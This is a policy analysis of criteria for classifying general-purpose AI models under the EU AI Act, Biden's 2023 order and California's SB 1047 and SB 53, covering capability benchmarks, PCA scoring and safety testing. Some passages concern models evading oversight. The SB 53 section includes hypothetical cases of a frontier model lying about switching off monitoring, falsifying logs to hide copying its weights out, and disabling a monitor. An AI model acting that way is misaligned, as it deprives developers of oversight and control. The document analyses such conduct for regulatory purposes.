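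Vanschoren therefore wants safety benchmarks to serve as a "propensity filter" that identifies models with dangerous characteristics, regardless of their general intelligence. A regulator would then have direct evidence of harmful behaviour instead of having to infer possible harm from ability. He also thinks that too broad a class would burden developers, especially small ones, while too narrow a class would leave serious dangers unexamined.

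The filter is indirect because a model can pass a safety benchmark either by refusing to answer a dangerous question, such as how to make a nerve agent, or by not knowing the answer. Either way it gets a good score, but only a model that refuses would become dangerous if someone removed its guardrails. Failing also depends on both knowledge and willingness to answer.

### Two tiers of testing

Thorough safety testing is expensive, so Vanschoren would reserve most of it for models that have passed a cheaper screen.

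Tier 1 applies to every general-purpose model. Evaluators run a low-cost set of capability benchmarks and efficient tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control. The tests may involve conversations with a simulated user. A model is generally exempt from further safety testing if it scores below a minimum capability level and shows no warning signs of manipulation or loss of control. Vanschoren reasons that a weak model would probably not cause widespread harm, but he makes an exception for weak models designed for or deployed in highly sensitive domains.

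Tier 2 applies to models above the minimum capability level, and to models of any capability for high-risk uses such as medical diagnostics or critical infrastructure. These models face more rigorous benchmarks for specific systemic risks, such as cyber offence, manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

A weak model that raises a red flag loses its exemption in tier 1, but Vanschoren doesn't include it in his list of models that enter tier 2. His final recommendations also omit it, mentioning only capable models and models for high-risk domains. Presumably he means it to enter tier 2, because otherwise the red flag would have no consequence. A regulator who adopted the scheme would have to say so explicitly.

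A more serious gap concerns weak models with a dangerous skill. Tier 1 includes tests for manipulation and loss of control, but not for skill with pathogens or computer intrusion. A general-purpose model with mediocre overall scores and unusually good knowledge of pathogens could therefore get the exemption without anyone testing that knowledge. The exception for sensitive domains would help if the developer had built the model for biology, but not if the model had acquired the knowledge from a broad training set. Yet Vanschoren argues for safety benchmarks by pointing to a very similar kind of model.

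He would also leave it to a multidisciplinary group of experts to set the minimum capability level and decide what counts as a red flag. He gives no pass mark for tier 2. He reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 kinds of hazard. If regulators treated a 10% failure rate as proof of a harmful propensity, many ordinary models would be classed as having one.

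### Both conditions or either one?

It is unclear whether a model must meet both conditions to enter the class. Vanschoren's final recommendation is to classify models "based on a combination of" high-impact capabilities and demonstrated harmful propensities. This sounds as if both are required, which would exempt a highly capable model that did well on the safety benchmarks.

Other passages point to an OR rule. Vanschoren writes that safety benchmarks can identify models with harmful propensities "even if not among the strongest in terms of general intelligence". He also says that a lack of frontier capabilities doesn't make a model safe. The name "dual-trigger" is ambiguous, because two triggers could work separately or only together.

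The tiers don't settle whether the rule is AND or OR either. Tier 2 tests can't change the classification of a weak model under an AND rule, because it stays out of the class whatever the result, or of a capable model under an OR rule, because its capability has already put it in. But Vanschoren sends both kinds of model to tier 2. All of those tests would affect classification only if the tier 2 results alone decided it for every model that got that far. The scheme would then be close to behaviour-only screening with a cheap initial filter.

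Vanschoren does not state such a rule, and he may not have intended a mechanical one. He describes a framework that "could inform" classification, and he doubts that a simple numerical score can establish a model's full risk profile. Tier 2 results could also help reduce a model's risks after classification. Still, providers need to know whether a good safety score can take their model out of the class.

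His argument supports an OR rule, or a lower capability threshold for models with harmful propensities, better than it supports the AND rule he recommends. Requiring both conditions could not bring in the weaker but dangerous models he worries about overlooking. An AND rule is also harder to reconcile with Article 51, under which high-impact capabilities are normally enough for a systemic-risk classification. An OR rule has a different legal problem, because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which a weak model lacks.

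### Capability measures among the safety benchmarks

Several of the tests that Vanschoren lists as safety benchmarks measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. The table gives one or two of his examples for each of the four risks that the EU code requires providers to assess.

| Risk | Vanschoren's example | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | CyberSecEval, a set of tests from Meta | Offensive skill, misuse of tools, and vulnerability to hidden instructions |
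| CBRN threats | Evaluations of whether models could enable weapons development | Dangerous skill, and willingness to help |
| Harmful manipulation | MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money | Skill at persuasion |
| Harmful manipulation | OpenDeception, which simulates fraud and emotional deception | Intention to deceive, and success at it |
| Loss of control | METR's time horizon | General capability at long tasks |

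The time horizon is the clearest mismatch. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, defines it as the length of task an agent can complete on its own with 50% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. An agent with a horizon of ten hours can do more without supervision than one with a horizon of ten minutes, so the measure is relevant to loss of control. But it does not show whether the agent would resist correction or pursue goals that nobody gave it.

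If a rule required both capability and a harmful propensity, and a long time horizon counted as the propensity, almost every leading model would meet both conditions. The two tests would then screen only for capability. A fixed time-horizon limit would also soon cover ordinary models. Vanschoren cites a doubling of the time horizon about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

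The mismatch matters less under an OR rule, because a dangerous skill can trigger the rule without being labelled a propensity. The regulator would still need to decide, for each benchmark, whether to measure skill, propensity or both. Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature, particularly for manipulation and loss of control, and asks policymakers to fund better ones.

### Turning capability benchmarks into one score

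The capability half of the framework comes from a companion study. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine a model's benchmark scores into a single number and compare it with the number for a reference model. They propose six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions with ten answer options each.
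- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes.
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark.
- HumanEval, a set of fairly simple coding problems.
- A subset of SWE-bench Verified, in which an AI agent solves software problems.
- A subset of MLE-bench, in which an agent does machine-learning engineering.

They chose widely used public benchmarks that, as a rough guide, cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days.

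To combine the scores, they use principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method for summarising many correlated measurements with a few numbers. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so one weighted sum can capture much of the difference between them. The method has five steps:

1. The regulator draws up a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
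2. It puts the benchmarks on a common scale. From each score xᵢ it subtracts the benchmark's mean mᵢ, then divides by a scale factor sᵢ.
3. PCA finds the weights cᵢ that make the weighted sum of these scaled scores vary as much as possible between models. This sum is the first principal component, or PC1, and the study interprets it as general capability.
4. Any new model gets the score PC1 = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ.
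5. The regulator chooses a reference model that it considers borderline, and uses that model's PC1 as the threshold.

Once the regulator has fixed the means, scale factors and weights, the formula reduces to a simple sum. In the study's worked example, which uses the first four benchmarks and 33 models, it is:

PC1 = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

M is the score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval, all as fractions, so 73.5% is 0.735. GPT-4o, the illustrative reference model, scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902. Multiplying each score by its weight gives 1.91, 1.44, 1.09 and 1.79. These add up to 6.23, and subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.98. The study's figure is 0.993 because it is based on unrounded weights. The table shows some of the study's other results.

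| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.792 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.775 | 0.561 | 0.566 | 0.939 | 1.779 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.108 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 |
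| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.523 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.658 |

Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o. If the reference were o1-preview instead, only two would qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o to illustrate the position in February 2025 and thought that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference by July. They leave the choice of reference model to the enforcement authority, which would make it on legal, policy and risk grounds, since the ranking alone can't determine where the legal cutoff should be.

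PCA matters little in this example because the four benchmarks contribute almost equally to PC1, at between 23% and 26% each. A plain average of the four scores, with GPT-4o's average as the threshold, would select the same nine models. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar simplified version, with scores from 0 to 1, and recommend it if the authority wants something easier to explain. A good argument for it is that a provider who disputes a classification could check an average by hand.

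Either version discards a lot of information. PC1 accounts for 69% of the variation in the benchmark results. Much of the rest reflects models' different strengths, such as being good at mathematics but poor at science questions.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also test how stable the ranking is, using Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to the scores gave a tau of 0.91, and leaving out any one benchmark gave a tau between 0.91 and 0.93. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but call the analysis preliminary. Although the overall ranking is fairly stable, a small change in score can still change how a model near the threshold is classified. Mistral Large misses the threshold by 0.05, and an extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond alone would have put it in the class.

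Llama 3.1 405B shows how the method can give a different result from the compute presumption. The Austrian regulator RTR estimates that Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That is almost four times the EU threshold, which triggers the Act's presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. Its benchmark score, however, is well below GPT-4o's. A provider could use a result like this to argue that its model is mediocre despite its size.

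The example also contains clear errors, which Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek-R1 ranked close to last because it kept reaching its limit on tokens, the units of text a model produces, before it submitted an answer. This faulty test setup placed it far below much simpler models, and a provider who wanted to stay out of the class could try to get the same result on purpose. In response, the study proposes specifying the test procedure in detail and letting the authority's result override the provider's if the authority gets a much better score with the same methods.

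Hobbhahn and colleagues propose running the benchmarks in stages to save money. The first stage excludes models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The second excludes models below 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5, and only the remaining models take the more expensive tests. The percentages are illustrative, but on the study's own data, the MMLU-Pro cut-off alone removes 19 of the 33 models, and none of the cut-offs removes any of the nine that reach the threshold.

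### How soon the benchmarks wear out

A benchmark stops being useful for finding the most advanced models when they all score close to the maximum. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the three most capable models are within 1 percentage point of its ceiling, which is normally 100%. The regulator may set a lower ceiling if the answer key contains errors. They recommend reviewing the benchmarks every six months and replacing saturated ones.

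The three models with the highest PC1 in the worked example are o3-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini. Applying the rule to their scores gives the result for early 2025.

| Benchmark | Scores of the three most capable models | Saturated under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 79.2%, 81.3%, 73.9% | No |
| GPQA-diamond | 66.2%, 71.7%, 59.6% | No |
| MATH-level-5 | 95.2%, 73.0%, 88.0% | No |
| HumanEval | 97.0%, 95.1%, 93.9% | No |

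Hobbhahn and colleagues nonetheless thought it plausible that HumanEval no longer meaningfully separated frontier models by May 2025. Their rule for declaring a benchmark saturated is therefore stricter than their own judgement, and it could keep a benchmark in use long after it had stopped distinguishing between the leading models. They also suspect that some GPQA-diamond questions are unanswerable, in which case that benchmark might never count as saturated unless the regulator lowered the ceiling.

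These results are too old to decide which benchmarks belong in the set in late 2026. Judging the four benchmarks now would require scores for today's three most capable models under the study's test conditions. The model must see no worked examples and reason step by step, and on three of the four benchmarks its score must be the average of three runs. Developers' headline scores may not meet these conditions. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most of the best MMLU-Pro results came from elaborate setups, with 32 examples in the prompt and the best of eight answers.

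Newer evidence points to a different problem with SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If correct solutions always failed on those problems, the highest achievable score would be about 84%, and the benchmark would be saturated once the three best models reached about 83%.

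Even a lower ceiling might not fix SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the expected solution may pass a faulty test, so a very high score could reflect memory more than skill. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates the benchmark "Flawed". The regulator would do better to replace it than to keep adjusting its ceiling, but that would leave MLE-bench as the only proposed benchmark that tests a model as an agent.

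Saturation also limits the PC1 formula. A model with perfect scores on all four benchmarks would get 4.90, and one with 99% on each would get 4.80. The formula could still distinguish both from GPT-4o, but it could barely distinguish them from each other. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold has to keep up with those models, and saturated benchmarks are least informative about them. New benchmarks would change the formula's weights and scale, so the regulator would need to retest the reference model and set a new threshold.

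### Reach as a third criterion

Vanschoren's framework is part of a three-part recommendation. The remaining criterion is reach, which Röttger and colleagues define as the number of people who interact directly with a particular model. They are mainly concerned about bias. A model that subtly favours one political view may have little effect on each user but a large effect on society if millions of people use it, even if the model isn't at the frontier. They propose that companies offering models report each month how many users sent each model more than a set number of requests through an app, a website or a programming interface. The authority would add up the figures for each model. Only companies above a reporting threshold, probably in the thousands of users, would have to report, and reach would probably count towards systemic risk only when a model had millions of users. Counting users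 of models is harder than counting users of services, as the Digital Services Act does, because one service may offer several models and one model may run in many services. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the EU should adopt the criterion, since it would extend the burden to more providers and might draw attention away from frontier risks.

### Three invented models

Three imaginary models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, show how the scheme would work. Suppose the regulator uses GPT-4o's score of 0.99 as both the minimum for tier 2 and the threshold for high-impact capabilities. Vanschoren doesn't say whether these should be the same. Suppose also that a model counts as having a harmful propensity if it fails more than 10% of the tier 2 tests.

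Alder is capable and benign. It scores 80% on MMLU-Pro, 65% on GPQA-diamond, 80% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval, which gives a PC1 of 2.68. It raises no red flags in tier 1, but it is capable enough to require tier 2 testing, where it fails 2% of the tests.

Birch is weaker and harmful. It scores 60%, 35%, 40% and 80%, for a PC1 of −0.04. The capability screen would stop after MMLU-Pro, because 60% is below the 65% cut-off. But in conversations with a simulated user, Birch keeps trying to frighten the user into sending it money. This is a red flag for manipulation, so Birch loses the exemption. If the regulator then admits Birch to tier 2, Birch fails 25% of the tests.

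Cedar is capable and harmful. Its capability scores are the same as Alder's, but it fails 25% of the tier 2 tests.

| Model | PC1 | Both required (AND) | Either suffices (OR) | Tier 2 result decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2.68 | Out | In | Out |
| Birch | −0.04 | Out | In, if tested | In, if tested |
| Cedar | 2.68 | In | In | In |

Cedar is in the class on every reading, so the choice of rule matters only for Alder and Birch. If the tier 2 result determines membership, Birch is in the class and Alder is not, the reverse of what capability-only screening would produce.

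Tier 1 would miss a version of Birch that behaves well in conversation but gives unusually good advice on growing dangerous pathogens. This version would raise no red flag for manipulation or loss of control, its capability score would be low, and its provider would market it as an ordinary assistant. It would therefore get the exemption, and no evaluator would test it for biological risks. An OR rule would not help, because the regulator would never have the test result that puts the model in the class.

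Reach could also change the outcome. If Birch ran in a popular companion app with 8 million users in the EU, the regulator could count its reach towards systemic risk even though Birch is weak. The same would be true of Alder under an AND rule, because a model can do well on tests of weapons and cyber risks and still have a political slant that matters at scale. But Röttger and colleagues treat reach as one factor in an assessment, so having many users need not automatically put a model in the class.

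### What the Commission has taken up

The Commission does not appear to have adopted the dual-trigger framework. When the Joint Research Centre announced the six studies, it said it expected them to inform further policy and noted that the experts' work had already informed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. However, those guidelines did not replace compute with benchmarks. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes training compute as the measure the guidelines use to decide whether a model is general-purpose. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, later answers from the AI Office also link systemic-risk classification to compute thresholds.

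Lawmakers also did not use the 2026 Omnibus to add safety benchmarks. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that the Omnibus mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems and simplified procedures, and left the Act's core requirements unchanged. The AI Office's first requests for information, in August 2026, covered safety and security measures, copyright and summaries of training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* does not mention any questions about which models belong in the top class.

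The Commission has moved closer to Vanschoren's proposals on funding and testing. It has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including a contract for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents, according to its answers on the Act. This work could produce some of the tests he wants policymakers to fund. In the Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop, the AI Office also asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations". But these evaluations would cover models with systemic risk, so they would help the Commission supervise models already in that class, not decide which models enter it.

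Providers therefore still have considerable influence over how their models are classified. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers' own criteria partly determine what "frontier" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation, and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without telling providers how to make them. Vanschoren would go further and have regulators help define the benchmarks and oversee their development, with common test procedures that make it harder for a provider to choose conditions that make its model look safe.

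## United States rules: from dangerous skills to compute and revenue

Vanschoren proposed adding hazardous properties to a European definition based on capability. Rules in the United States began with a definition that included such properties, but later dropped them. A 2023 presidential order defined the models of concern partly by dangerous skills, such as helping people make biological weapons. California's 2025 law defines them by training compute alone and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with high revenue. Under that law, dangerous skills and behaviour matter only once a model is within its scope.

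### The dual-use foundation model

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, on 30 October 2023. It introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". To count as one, a model had to meet general conditions of breadth and size:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data itself.
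- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.

It also had to be dangerous. The order asked for "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the national economy, or public health or safety. It named three such risks:

- The model makes it substantially easier for people without expertise to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
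- It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in the software of many kinds of target.
- It makes it possible to evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

These were examples, so another risk of similar weight could also qualify.

The definition is an AND rule that combines breadth and parameter count with dangerous skills. Breadth and parameter count reveal little about how well a model performs, and a badly trained model with 70 billion parameters would meet both of those requirements. The dangerous-skills requirement therefore determined most classifications. The parameter minimum mattered mainly for small models, since it excluded a model with 7 billion parameters even if that model could provide extensive information about pathogens.

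The order treats deception as something a model can do well, whereas the EU code also treats it as a propensity. Under the order's wording, a model that could fool its overseers when told to would seem to qualify, even if it never did so unprompted.

The order also disregarded safeguards. A model met the definition if it "could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous performance, and technical measures to stop users from reaching the unsafe capabilities did not exempt it. A provider could not have argued, as in the example from Hacker and colleagues, that near-perfect guardrails kept its model out of the class. This is sensible for a model whose weights might leak or whose refusals a user might train away. It also makes the definition harder to apply, because besides testing what the model does when asked, an evaluator has to try modifying it and judge whether the modification was easy.

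### Why a number took the definition's place

The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models. The reports had to cover training plans, the protection and ownership of model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The Secretary also had to define the technical conditions that would trigger this duty. Until then, it applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

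Neither breadth nor dangerous skill appears in that interim rule. A sufficiently large weather model would have been subject to it.

A similar rule covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, so the two thresholds are roughly consistent. The order also used compute in place of capability in its rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies, which concerned models with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Until the Secretary defined those capabilities, a model was presumed to have them if it needed more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster of that size. Unlike the EU Act, the order gave developers no procedure for rebutting this presumption.

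Timing explains much of this, because a company had to report while it was still planning a model, when there was nothing to test. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that regulating by capabilities and risks would be more direct. But developers know a model's compute in advance, while they often learn what it can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then, someone may have stolen it or used it to cause serious harm.

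The tests were not ready either. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting duty and 270 days to produce guidance on red-teaming. A definition based on test results would have lacked agreed tests for at least six months.

The reports still had to cover dangerous skills. Until the guidance existed, a company had to include the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on using software tools to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication. This resembles the "screen, then test" rule, except that a good result did not exempt the model from reporting, and the interim wording covered only tests the company had chosen to run.

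When Pistillo and Villalobos checked Epoch AI's list at the end of December 2024, no known model exceeded the order's 10^26 threshold, although around 20 appeared to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. The duty could still apply to training runs that companies were planning. However, President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

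### California's exemption for models without a hazardous capability

California came closer to writing a workable combined criterion. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, set its scope by compute but offered developers an exemption, called a "positive safety determination" in the spring draft and a "limited duty exemption" in later drafts.

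The exemption turned on a defined term, "hazardous capability". In the California Legislature's version of 5 June 2024, this meant that someone could use the model to cause one of the following harms, and that the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
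- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be crimes if a person did them with the necessary intent;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

As in Biden's order, hidden capabilities counted. A model had a hazardous capability even if outside experts had to fine-tune the model to bring it out.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. It also had to allow a margin for safety and for later modifications, such as giving the model new tools or removing its safeguards. Under the previous draft, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The June text was a little more lenient and added that reasonable assurance doesn't mean full or practical certainty.

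A developer could claim the exemption before training began, which raised the same timing problem that Biden's order faced. The bill solved this by comparing the planned model with existing ones. The planned model qualified if its general capability would be no greater than that of a model already exempt, or of a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. Before training, the hazardous-property half of the rule was therefore in effect a second, more exact capability test. This test works for a company that uses a lot of compute to train an ordinary model, but it works badly for one that matches an older model's general capability while training on far more virology, because models with equal general capability can differ in their skill with pathogens.

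A developer that couldn't claim the exemption at the start could qualify later. Its safety protocol had to specify tests and the results that would be enough to provide the assurance. Until it qualified, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and refrain from training it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

SB 1047 covered a capable model with unclear test results by default, whereas a plain AND rule would leave it out until someone showed that it had the hazardous property. To take the model out, its developer had to show that the property was absent. The EU Act's exception for models without systemic risk has the same structure, but the Commission judges the provider's arguments. Under SB 1047, the developer made the judgement itself and certified it under penalty of perjury. A developer that made a mistake in good faith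 remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full duties.

The table shows both halves of the rule in three versions. The wording of the earliest and latest capability lines comes from Pistillo and Villalobos.

| Version of SB 1047 | Capability line | Hazardous half |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or enough compute to match the expected performance of a 2024 model above that line | Exemption if the developer could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability |
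| 5 June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Exemption if the developer could provide reasonable assurance |
| Final | As in June, or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million | No exemption |

Unlike later versions, the May version would still have covered a model if new methods let its developer reach the same benchmark performance with a third of the compute. The $100 million cost threshold introduced in June would have narrowed the scope over time, because computing tends to get cheaper and a run of 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than that. The bill also adjusted the threshold upwards for inflation. Dropping the benchmark test and adding the cost threshold made the scope easier to predict and tied it less closely to capability.

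### The veto and the first-filter reply

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the central passage of his veto message, in which he asked whether the threshold should depend on the cost and number of computations or whether "we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

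This argument applied more strongly to the final text than to the drafts, because the final text lacked the exemption, which took actual risk into account. The exemption could have released large models that posed little danger, but small models that posed a great deal would still have fallen outside the rules, because hazardous capability was considered only for models above the compute threshold.

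Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter. Belfield explains that a training run above the threshold triggers closer scrutiny and evaluations to check whether the model is dangerous. Newsom's alternative of evaluating a system's actual risks also needs some first filter, because a regulator has to choose which systems to evaluate, and nobody can run expensive weapons tests on every model.

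The reply applies less well to the final version of SB 1047 than to the drafts, because the final text no longer let a developer exempt a model by showing that it lacked dangerous skills. The reply also does not address Newsom's point about small, specialised models.

Newsom also demanded an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes him, along with a letter from members of Congress who saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. It argues that setting the standard of proof too high makes the proof harder to obtain, because companies disclose selectively and regulators lack the means to investigate. That argument supports rules that produce information, and California's next law consisted almost entirely of such rules.

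### SB 53: compute for scope, revenue for the heavier duties

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws, sets out three definitions that together determine its scope:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
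- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

The law keeps the general part of Biden's definition almost intact, with compute in place of the parameter count, but drops the part about dangerous capabilities. It therefore covers frontier models whether or not they have any weapons knowledge, and excludes a model just below the compute threshold even if it passes every test of that knowledge.

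SB 53 also settles how to count compute across stages of training, which Pistillo and Villalobos found unclear in the federal order. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is therefore in scope, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

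Revenue is a rough measure of how much paperwork a company can afford, not of capability or danger. According to the act's findings, the aim is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A start-up with revenue of $40 million that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to publish a basic transparency report when it released the model, report serious incidents and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company with revenue of $5 billion that trained an identical model would also have to publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of the model.

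The compute threshold leaves out some models from smaller companies and some behind the frontier. According to the findings, such models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and more legislation may then be needed. Newsom's concern about small models is therefore left for later.

Hazardous properties come back through the safety framework. A large developer must define thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", assess its models against them and apply safeguards according to the results. The law leaves the thresholds to the company, but it does define the risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

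- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are also the three risks in Biden's 2023 order, where they helped determine which models the rules covered. Under the 2025 rules, developers of covered models must look for these risks.

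The compute threshold may change, but probably not towards a combined criterion. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, and recommend updates. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the definitions under review and the factors the act requires it to consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A test for dangerous skills or deception would do poorly on all three. Training compute does well on advance notice and simplicity, but less well on verification because the figures come from developers.

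### Behaviour as a reason to report

SB 53 gives a model's behaviour a legal effect of its own in one place, the definition of a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
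- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

Deception is the only one of these that requires no injury or other harm. Instead, it must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The clause is about propensity because it counts only deception that occurs when nobody had set out to make the model deceive. The following hypothetical cases show how these two limits would probably work.

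| Event | Reportable under the deception clause? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In a test designed to provoke deception, a frontier model lies about switching off its monitoring | No | The exception for evaluations applies |
| During routine programming for its developer, a frontier model falsifies logs to hide that it copied its own weights to an outside server | Probably yes | Nobody was testing for deception, and evading control is one of the catastrophic risks |
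| In a test of programming skill, a frontier model disables a monitor and conceals it | Yes, if the risk is materially higher | The test was not designed to elicit deception |
| A frontier model tricks a customer into buying something | No | It deceived a customer, not its developer |
| A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falsifies logs to hide that it copied its weights | No, though the law encourages a report | The model is below the compute line |

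The exception for evaluations is reasonable, because developers who had to report every deception they provoked in a test would have an incentive to run fewer tests. But it also means that the state doesn't learn through incident reports about a tendency that a developer has seen only in tests. A large developer might disclose the tendency in the summary of its risk assessments, if the company's own framework treats it as a catastrophic risk.

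A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Because the reporting period starts at discovery, a developer does not have to report deception by its model that it fails to detect. The duty is therefore only as effective as the developer's monitoring, which such deception can undermine.

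An incident report doesn't move a model into a stricter class, and the reporting provisions don't require the developer to withdraw or retrain it. From 2027 the Office will publish anonymized yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. These could eventually supply some of the evidence that critics of SB 1047 found missing.

The June draft of SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. Its definition included any autonomous behaviour by a covered model, other than at a user's request, that materially increased the risk of someone using a hazardous capability. The behaviour did not have to involve deception, and the draft made no exception for tests. A model that openly ignored an instruction to stop and began scanning outside networks might have met that definition. Under SB 53, the same conduct is a reportable incident only if it causes harm or involves deceiving the developer.

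### New York and Illinois

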